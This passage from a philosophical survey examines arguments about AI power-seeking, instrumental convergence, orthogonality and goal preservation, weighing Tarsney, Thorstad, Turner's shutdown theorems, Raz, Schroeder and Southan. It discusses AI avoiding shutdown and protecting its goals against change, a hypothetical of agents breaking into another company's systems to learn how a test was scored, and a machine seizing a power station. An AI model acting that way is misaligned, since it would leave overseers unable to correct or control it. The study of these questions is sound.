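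The more serious limit is that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two kinds of influence. With ten possible outcomes, the agent can either rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise any one outcome's probability to 0.25, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and all the others 1, while an agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and all the others 0.

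| Agent | Expected utility of ruling out one outcome | Expected utility of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent would rather be able to avoid the one bad outcome, and the second would rather be able to pursue the one good outcome. Tarsney's assumptions allow almost all random agents to be close to the first kind, or almost all to be close to the second. So we can't use any complete ranking by power to predict which option a random agent is more likely to choose. To predict that, we need to know whether the process that produces agents tends to make them easy or hard to please, which is the kind of information Sharadin said Bostrom lacked.

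The limit matters less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Both agents in the table would want that power. Tarsney thinks it would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it. We could infer much less about AI agents from convergence in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and seeking more power is very risky.

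Gallow and Tarsney also differ about how likely power-seeking would have to be before we should worry. Gallow stresses that an action may be unlikely even if there is a bias towards it, while Tarsney says a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough. Both points are right, but neither writer has shown that the chance is anywhere near that high for a real machine. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of actual AI agents will be random or close to it.

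### From random goals to real machines

Thorstad argues that even a proof that most agents seek some power would not complete the argument for catastrophe. That argument also needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people pursue money to some extent, but very few try to take over the world. Power also need not come at anyone else's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would all happily accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order without reducing the others' power.

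Thorstad considers informal and formal arguments for the stronger claim. A common informal argument is that developers will fail to give AI systems the goals they intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours to test treatments. Thorstad replies that this might happen if programmers had to write a simple goal directly into the machine, but that we can't assume a superintelligence would understand instructions so crudely, since language models already understand a good deal about morality. A defender could answer that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. Thorstad's reply therefore weakens Russell's example more than it weakens the general worry.

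His formal discussion focuses on theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. Once it shuts down, it stays in a single state for ever, whereas other choices let it keep moving among several. The theorems compare different arrangements of the same rewards among the states. At least as many of these arrangements favour keeping options open as favour shutting down, and in this sense "most" rewards favour avoiding shutdown.

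Thorstad objects that the result depends on how we divide up the states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave. In Dreamland it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most rewards favour going there. Either we could make AI safe by teaching it about Dreamland, which is hard to believe, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much the same and ignore their number. But if the number of states doesn't matter, we can't conclude much from shutdown being a single state. Elson's example of the coins in someone's pocket raised the same problem for average baselines.

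A further objection is that counting arrangements of rewards doesn't show how likely any of them are. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. If we swapped these values, he would rob her. If we added blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime. But this doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing and capacity to learn made such values very unlikely from the start. He thinks the same could be true of a superintelligence trained in reasonably good, though imperfect, conditions.

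The comparison with upbringing assumes that training gives machines decent values fairly reliably, which people who worry about AI deny. The objection holds without that assumption, because training makes some goals more likely than others, whether good or bad, and we can't learn which from a theorem that treats all rearrangements equally. We can't learn this from Tarsney's results either, if we apply them to trained systems.

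We have some evidence about what trained systems aim at, but not enough to tell how their goals are distributed. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks language models are less likely to go wrong in this way, because they learn from much more varied material. When he asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it still refused to consider giving people tumours. But a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of what it would actually do. Its behaviour is better evidence, but even that doesn't show which reasons it has. Suppose a group of AI agents went far beyond a limited test task and broke into another company's systems, apparently to find out how the scoring worked. They might value a high score for its own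 sake, treat it as a means to something else, or be repeating a pattern from training without having a goal in the relevant sense. And if they were all working on the same kind of task, their behaviour couldn't show that agents with very different goals would do the same.

### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. They take the argument to have two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people would lose control of it, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The first premise, they say, requires *general* intelligence, while the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at finding means to given ends. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow.

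The difference matters because a generally intelligent machine could presumably step back from its task and ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. Instrumental intelligence, as Bostrom defines it, doesn't require this ability. A defender of the argument could use the instrumental sense in both premises and claim that a machine might escape human control just by planning extremely well. The argument would then be valid in this respect, but its defender would have to show that planning skill alone is enough for escape. It would be strange if a machine could reason better than people about science, politics and its own design but couldn't think about its own goals.

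Still, a machine could think about its goal and keep it. Reflection would change the goal only if the machine found a reason to prefer another and was moved by it. Even if moral facts could supply such a reason, an excellent planner might be unable to grasp them, as Bostrom points out.

The two premises, as Müller and Cannon state them, also do not address convergence. Even if "intelligence" meant the same thing in both, they would show only that an uncontrollable machine *could* have a dangerous goal. Bostrom's convergence thesis is supposed to show that dangerous behaviour is likely, not just possible. But if general intelligence tended to lead machines towards some goals and away from others, their goals would not be spread out as they would be in a random draw, even if every combination of intelligence and goals remained possible. Whether reflection could have this effect depends partly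 on whether an agent can have a reason to give up a goal, or whether having the goal is enough to give the agent a reason to pursue it.

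## Whether having a goal gives a reason to pursue it

Promotionalism implies that an agent with a goal has a reason to do whatever promotes it, even if the goal is pointless or wicked. Sharadin grants Bostrom this and disputes only the claim that extreme resources promote almost any goal. Many philosophers, however, deny that adopting a goal gives anyone a reason to pursue it.

### Deciding to drink petrol

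Suppose there is a glass of petrol on the table and you have no reason to drink it. You then form the bizarre intention to fill your stomach with any liquid at all. If intending an end gave you a reason to take the means, you would now have a reason to drink the petrol, created just by your decision. Rippon, who gives this example, calls this the Bootstrapping Problem. Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, argues that if adopting an end automatically gave us a reason to pursue it, we could never make the mistake of adopting an end we had no reason to pursue.

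Raz makes the same point with the example of a man whose goal is to kill an innocent person. Raz thinks the man has no reason at all to buy poison, not even one that much stronger reasons outweigh. He concludes that our ends are not reasons and do not create them. Reasons come from what is worthwhile, such as a concert, a walk in the hills or an understanding of Kant. Everyone has a reason to engage with such things unless doing so is "deeply impossible", as it would be to attend the drinking party in Plato's *Symposium*. Under the facilitative principle, these reasons then pass to the means, whether or not the agent has adopted the end.

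Raz also has to explain why people seem to treat their goals as reasons. He answers that having an end normally involves believing it is worth having. Someone saving up for a trip down the Colorado River is moved by what she thinks is good about the trip, not by her decision to go. If she is wrong that the trip is worth taking, she is also wrong to think she has a reason to save.

This account has trouble with ties. If the viewer in Raz's film example decides on A, which is no better than B, he still seems to have just as much reason to buy a ticket for B. Raz accepts this unless the intention somehow strengthens the case for A. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) argues that views of this kind have unacceptable implications when an agent has several permissible options, but accepts that views on which intentions directly create reasons face the bootstrapping objection.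 It proposes that an instrumental reason is a reason to take the means *for the sake of the end*, not merely a reason to take the means.

### Take the means or drop the end

If having an end doesn't give people a reason to pursue it, it is harder to explain what is wrong with those who don't pursue their ends. Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but has no intention of ever making one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car would be a good purchase. Rippon contrasts "clever" agents, who take the means to ends they have no reason to pursue, with "obtuse" agents, who have such ends but don't take the means. The clever agent seems more rational. But if neither agent has a reason to take the means, the clever one is not responding to reasons any better than the obtuse one.

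A common solution is the wide-scope requirement, which lets the ruler in the earlier example avoid intending a murder by giving up power. Rippon defends a version of it that concerns reasons. It differs from the principle that causes the bootstrapping problem only in what the reason is a reason for:

- **Narrow scope:** if you intend the end, then you have a reason to take the means.
- **Wide scope:** you have a reason to make it the case that, if you intend the end, you take the means.

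You can comply with the wide-scope principle by taking the means or by dropping the end. So if you intend to fill your stomach with any liquid, the principle doesn't imply that you have a reason to drink petrol. Rippon compares drawing that conclusion to a mistake about necessity. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. But even when the cat is on the mat, it doesn't follow that something is *necessarily* on the mat, since the mat could have been empty.

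Raz thinks a reason for the means follows anyway. He argues that if you have a reason to do at least one of two things, you have a reason to do each. The wide-scope principle gives you a reason either to drop your intention or to drink the petrol, so it gives you a reason to drink the petrol. Rippon blames this inference on the ambiguity of the word "or".

Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, finds Raz's inference natural. If you have a reason to buy a gallon of milk and the shop sells two brands, it seems to follow that you have a reason to buy each one. (Schroeder points out that the same inference fails for "ought", since it doesn't follow that you ought to buy the first brand if you ought to buy milk.) But the inference is convincing for milk partly because nothing is wrong with either brand. It is much less convincing when the choice is between a pill and a missile, and drinking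 petrol is more like using the missile than buying either brand of milk.

The wide-scope requirement faces a further problem when an agent can't drop its end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* supposes that the ruler can't change his intention to stay in power or his belief that this requires him to intend to kill his rival. He can then comply with the requirement only by intending to kill his rival. If he ought to comply, and if we ought to take the necessary means to whatever we ought to do, then he ought to intend to kill his rival.

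People can usually revise their goals, but designers might build a machine that could not. Suppose its goal is to count all the sand on a beach, and it believes it can do this only if it intends to seize a power station. If the machine ought to be coherent, then it ought to intend to seize the power station. One could avoid this conclusion by denying that agents always have a reason to be coherent. The machine would then be irrational if it did not intend the seizure, but it might have no reason to be rational. John Broome, who helped to develop the wide-scope view, later came to regard it as an open question whether agents always have such a reason.

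Raz's own explanation is similar in this respect. He thinks the woman who never makes an offer for the car is malfunctioning, because her ability to respond to what she takes to be reasons has broken down. He doesn't think this gives her a reason to make an offer. Schroeder replies that Raz describes good functioning as an ideal, and that there must be some reason to live up to that ideal. If there is, the woman has a reason either to make an offer or to give up on the car, and by Raz's own inference she has a reason to make an offer.

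Schroeder supports this by saying that good functioning is generally likely to have good consequences. That is true, but it may not help in the cases that matter. A would-be murderer who is too disorganised to buy poison is malfunctioning, and everyone is better off for it. Raz could accept that most people have a reason to function well most of the time but deny that this man has one now.

### Reasons that come from desires

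Schroeder instead suggests accepting that anyone who has an end has a reason to take whatever means are necessary for it. The standard counterexample is a person whose end is to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn. She will need security clearance, but it sounds false to say that she has a reason to apply for it.

Schroeder thinks the claim that someone has such a reason sounds false only because the reason is so weak. He defends the president's reason to launch the missile in the same way. He tests this explanation by making an absurd claim in stages. First he says that you have a reason to eat your car. Then he says what the reason is: the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron. Finally he adds that this is about as poor as a reason can be, and that you would be irrational even to consider acting on it. Schroeder expects the claim to sound less crazy at each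 stage, because each stage makes it clearer that he doesn't mean a reason worth acting on.

The claim does become less crazy, but this doesn't help the grass-counter much. Iron is good for people, so Raz could also allow that the iron in a car is a very poor reason to eat the car. The example shows that we can overlook weak reasons, but it leaves open whether a worthless end supplies any reason at all.

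A better argument for Schroeder's view is that taking the means and dropping the end don't seem to be equally good responses to having an end. If you have promised to help a friend move house, you can keep the promise by helping her, or escape it by persuading her to release you. Schroeder thinks that, in the same way, someone who takes the means does what the end gave her a reason to do, while someone who drops the end just gets rid of the reason. The wide-scope principle treats both simply as ways of complying with it.

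Schroeder also draws an analogy with evidence. If you see Tom Grabit leave the library and pull a book from under his shirt, you have a reason to believe that he stole it. The reason becomes weaker if you learn that Tom has an identical twin. It becomes weaker again if you learn of a third identical sibling, so some of it must have remained after you learned about the twin. If you then notice cameras and hear a director shout "Cut!", the reason seems to disappear. Schroeder suggests that it has only become extremely weak, and that the wickedness or pointlessness of an end might likewise weaken a reason without removing it.

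But some discoveries may remove a reason altogether. Even if Tom has three identical siblings, what you saw makes it somewhat more likely that he is a thief. If you know that he was acting in a film, what you saw may not make it any more likely. So the analogy leaves open whether the pointlessness of counting grass only weakens the reason to do it, as in the siblings case, or removes that reason, as may happen in the film case.

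Schroeder is unsure what to say about ends if they are intentions. His own view is that reasons for action come from desires. This somewhat weakens the petrol example, because people can form an intention at will but usually can't start wanting something just by deciding to. But if a man already wants to drink petrol, Schroeder's view still implies that he has a reason to drink it, though perhaps one with hardly any weight.

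### A machine that only counts sand

Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. On Schroeder's view, if that goal is enough like a desire, the AI has a reason to count the sand and a reason to do what would help. But Bostrom also allows for powerful systems so alien that nothing in them clearly corresponds to human beliefs or desires. On a desire-based view, such a system might have no reasons at all, even if it were very good at getting the sand counted.

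On Raz's view, it is doubtful that even the first machine has a reason to count. Unless there is something worthwhile about knowing how much sand is on Boracay, the machine's goal gives it no reason that could pass to building a larger computer.

The machine might still have a reason to build a computer, because the facilitative principle applies to agents whatever their ends are. If the computer would help doctors cure a disease, the machine could have a reason to build it for that purpose, just as anyone else could. So Raz's view allows agents with very different goals to share instrumental reasons. But these reasons don't help us predict what the machine will do. It doesn't care about curing diseases, so it might ignore them, just as it might ignore its reasons not to harm people.

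Anyone who agrees with Raz and wants to keep Bostrom's prediction must therefore restate it without appealing to reasons. They could say that a system that plans well for its goal will tend to gather resources, because the best plan for most goals involves gathering them. This is fairly easy to do because the narrow definition of intelligence in Bostrom's 2012 paper already sets aside what he calls "normatively thicker" ideas of rationality. He wants to know what different systems would do, and a machine that falls short of those richer standards could still be very powerful.

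Bostrom notes that his orthogonality thesis can draw support from David Hume's theory that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, but doesn't depend on it. Hume's theory is about what motivates agents, whereas Schroeder's is about what gives them reasons, so a person could consistently accept Hume's theory and agree with Raz about reasons. She would then expect the machine to count sand because it wants to, but deny that it has any reason to do so.

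The restatement makes the convergence thesis harder to establish in one respect. Having *some* reason to seek extreme resources is no longer enough, because a good planner will seek them only if its best plan involves them. Coherence alone also doesn't guarantee that a machine will follow any plan for its goal, since it could stay coherent by dropping the goal.

Raz might also question whether skill at planning is separate from skill at choosing goals. He argues that reasoning about means has no special standards of its own. For example, weakness of will and chronic dithering can stop someone from taking the means to her ends, but they can also stop her from adopting ends she knows she should adopt. If planning and choosing goals depend on the same abilities, a superb planner might also be good at judging which goals are worthwhile.

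Sobel still distinguishes failing to act on one's own view of what matters, which he calls an "executive" failure, from failing to discover what matters. Suppose a woman believes that something valuable is at A and nothing worthwhile is at B, when the reverse is true. If she absent-mindedly goes to B, she ends up in the right place but has still made an executive mistake. Sobel compares the distinction to the difference between an invalid argument and a valid one with false premises. Bostrom's argument requires only a machine that makes no executive mistakes. Even if a dithering machine would be bad at both planning and choosing goals, it doesn't follow that a decisive one would be good at both.

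### Keeping a promise and maximising promise-keeping

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at noon. You could instead spend the hour phoning five strangers, each of whom would then keep a promise they would otherwise have broken. If your end is that people keep their promises, making the calls promotes it better, because five promises would be kept and one broken instead of the reverse. But many people who care about promises would meet their friend, and would say that caring about promises means, above all, keeping your own.

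Philosophers often describe this as the difference between promoting a value and honouring it. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan credits T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) with an argument that not everything of fundamental value is something to be promoted.

Sylvan gives the example of someone who wants to respect a housemate's privacy and so decides to knock and wait for an answer before going into her room. Knocking is what respecting her privacy amounts to on this occasion, not a means of bringing about a state of affairs in which her privacy is respected. By contrast, a government that disarms to bring about peace is taking a means to an end. Sylvan leaves open whether people should think about privacy this way, and whether doing so is right only because it has good results.

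If there are ends of this kind, promotionalism implies that people who have them have reasons they would not recognise. For example, someone who cares about privacy would have a reason to search one person's room whenever this would prevent five other searches.

The promotionalist can reply by describing the goal more carefully. Perhaps your goal is to keep your own promises, rather than for people in general to keep theirs. Meeting your friend promotes that goal, and telephoning the strangers doesn't. A critic can then suppose that breaking today's promise would enable you to keep five of your own next week. The promotionalist answers that your goal is to avoid breaking a promise *now*. Philosophers call this strategy consequentialising. Sylvan cites James Dreier and Douglas Portmore as defenders and Schroeder as a critic.

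The promotionalist can probably describe a goal in enough detail to match whatever an honourable person would do. But we work out that goal from what she already seems to have reason to do, so it is hard to see how the goal could explain the reason. If someone asked why you were going to meet your friend, you would say that you had promised her, and you would be unlikely to mention an aim of minimising the number of promises you break at noon.

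Even if this reply successfully defends promotionalism, it doesn't defend the claim that almost every goal favours gathering resources. Two machines could both have goals concerned only with honesty. If one machine's goal is to minimise lying in the world, it could use almost unlimited resources to watch people and silence liars. The other machine's goal might be only never to lie itself, which it can achieve by saying nothing and would achieve just as well if someone switched it off.

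Some goals of the second kind are more demanding. A machine that wants to keep a promise may have to go on operating until it has done so, and may need money to do it. A machine might also combine a goal of each kind, such as calculating pi without lying. It could still have a strong reason to seek computers, but not to get them by fraud. Bostrom's main examples (counting sand, calculating pi and making paperclips) are all goals that an agent pursues by bringing something about, and his argument is most persuasive for goals like these.

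### Whether an agent has a reason to keep its goal

Bostrom claims that agents will usually protect their final goals, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Arguments for convergence rely only on means-rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

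In a version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on Monday, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day Monday but doesn't press the button. On Tuesday she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't failing to take the means to anything she wants. It is hard to find a time when she fails to pursue a goal she has at that time.

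One objection is that Marian makes her mistake on Monday. If she had thrown away the paint that night while still intending to finish the wall, everyone would agree that she was irrational then, even though the wall would not go unpainted until Tuesday. Letting her goal lapse seems to be the same mistake. Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They answer that a goal is an exception to the usual rule about means. Marian fails at something she still wants to do if she loses the paint, whereas if she loses the goal, she no longer has it when the wall goes unpainted.

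A critic can reply that means-rationality concerns whether one takes the necessary means, not whether one eventually fails. On Monday Marian still intends to paint the wall, and she knows she will finish it only if she presses the button. If she doesn't intend to press it, she already violates the usual coherence requirement on Monday, whatever happens on Tuesday.

The wide-scope version of that requirement partly supports Southan, Ward and Semler, because it allows Marian to drop her end. If she gives up on the blue wall on Monday evening, she goes straight from one coherent state of mind to another. But she can't coherently keep intending to finish the wall while knowingly letting the intention disappear overnight. So their argument works better for an agent that abandons its goal than for one that still has the goal but declines to protect it.

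A promotion principle can give Marian a reason to press the button in either case. Suppose she has a 0.9 chance of getting a blue wall if she presses it and a 0.1 chance if she doesn't, because a neighbour might finish the job. Pressing the button promotes a goal she has on Monday, so according to promotionalism she has a reason on Monday to press it. By Bedke's formula, this reason has 0.8 of the weight of her reason to have a blue wall. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and denies only that giving it up is instrumentally irrational. His view is consistent with Marian having a reason to press the button, because failing to act on a reason is not always irrational.

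Another objection appeals to utility functions, which assign a score to each outcome. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the argument that a machine that maximises such a function will never do anything it predicts will change the function, since it would then stop maximising the original one. Whether this is true depends on how the machine scores the future. Suppose a machine that makes paperclips can keep its goal or switch tonight to baking cakes. It makes 100 paperclips today either way, and tomorrow it will make 100 more if it keeps its goal or 100 cakes if it switches.

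| What the machine counts | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips on both days | 200 | 100 |
| Paperclips today only | 100 | 100 |
| Each day, whatever it wants on that day | 200 | 200 |

Only the first machine would lose anything by switching. The third would prefer to switch if it could adopt an easier goal and score 1,000 tomorrow. The machines in Bostrom's argument are like the first, because they want as many paperclips as possible over the whole future. But it is too strong to say that they would never change their goals. Bostrom points out that an agent may serve its present goals better by deleting part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store and is very unlikely to affect any decision.

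Southan replies to objections of this kind that the paper has a "narrow target". His point is that instrumental rationality alone doesn't imply that AI systems will protect their goals. The paper does not predict what any particular machine will do, and he finds it plausible that AI systems will have preferences that lead them to protect their goals. But on the theory that rational agents maximise expected utility, the first machine would be irrational to switch, because switching has the lower expected utility when it chooses. Southan, Ward and Semler therefore need a less demanding theory of instrumental rationality. Gallow assumes the more demanding theory when he finds that agents with random desires tend to keep them.

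The paper's answer to the delay objection is most convincing when a goal matters to an agent only while the agent has it. Someone who plans to eat cake at a party on Tuesday probably wants the cake only if she still feels like it then. If she loses her taste for cake on Monday night, the change doesn't frustrate anything she wanted. Marian's goal might be like this, or she might want the wall to be blue whether or not she still cares on Tuesday. In the second case, she has something to lose by giving up the goal on Monday.

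Southan also asks whether the fact that a goal is final is itself a reason to keep it. A promotionalist can say that it isn't. On this view, Marian's reason to keep her goal is that keeping it will help get the wall painted, so she would have no such reason if the neighbour were certain to paint it anyway.

Raz would ask whether a blue wall is worth having. A pacifist offered a pill that would make him want to kill has a reason to refuse it on both Schroeder's view and Raz's, since taking it would frustrate his desire for peace and endanger people whose lives are valuable. If someone offered to remove the sand-counting machine's interest in sand, the machine would have a reason to refuse on Schroeder's view, provided its goal counts as a desire. On Raz's view, it would have a reason only if counting sand is worthwhile.
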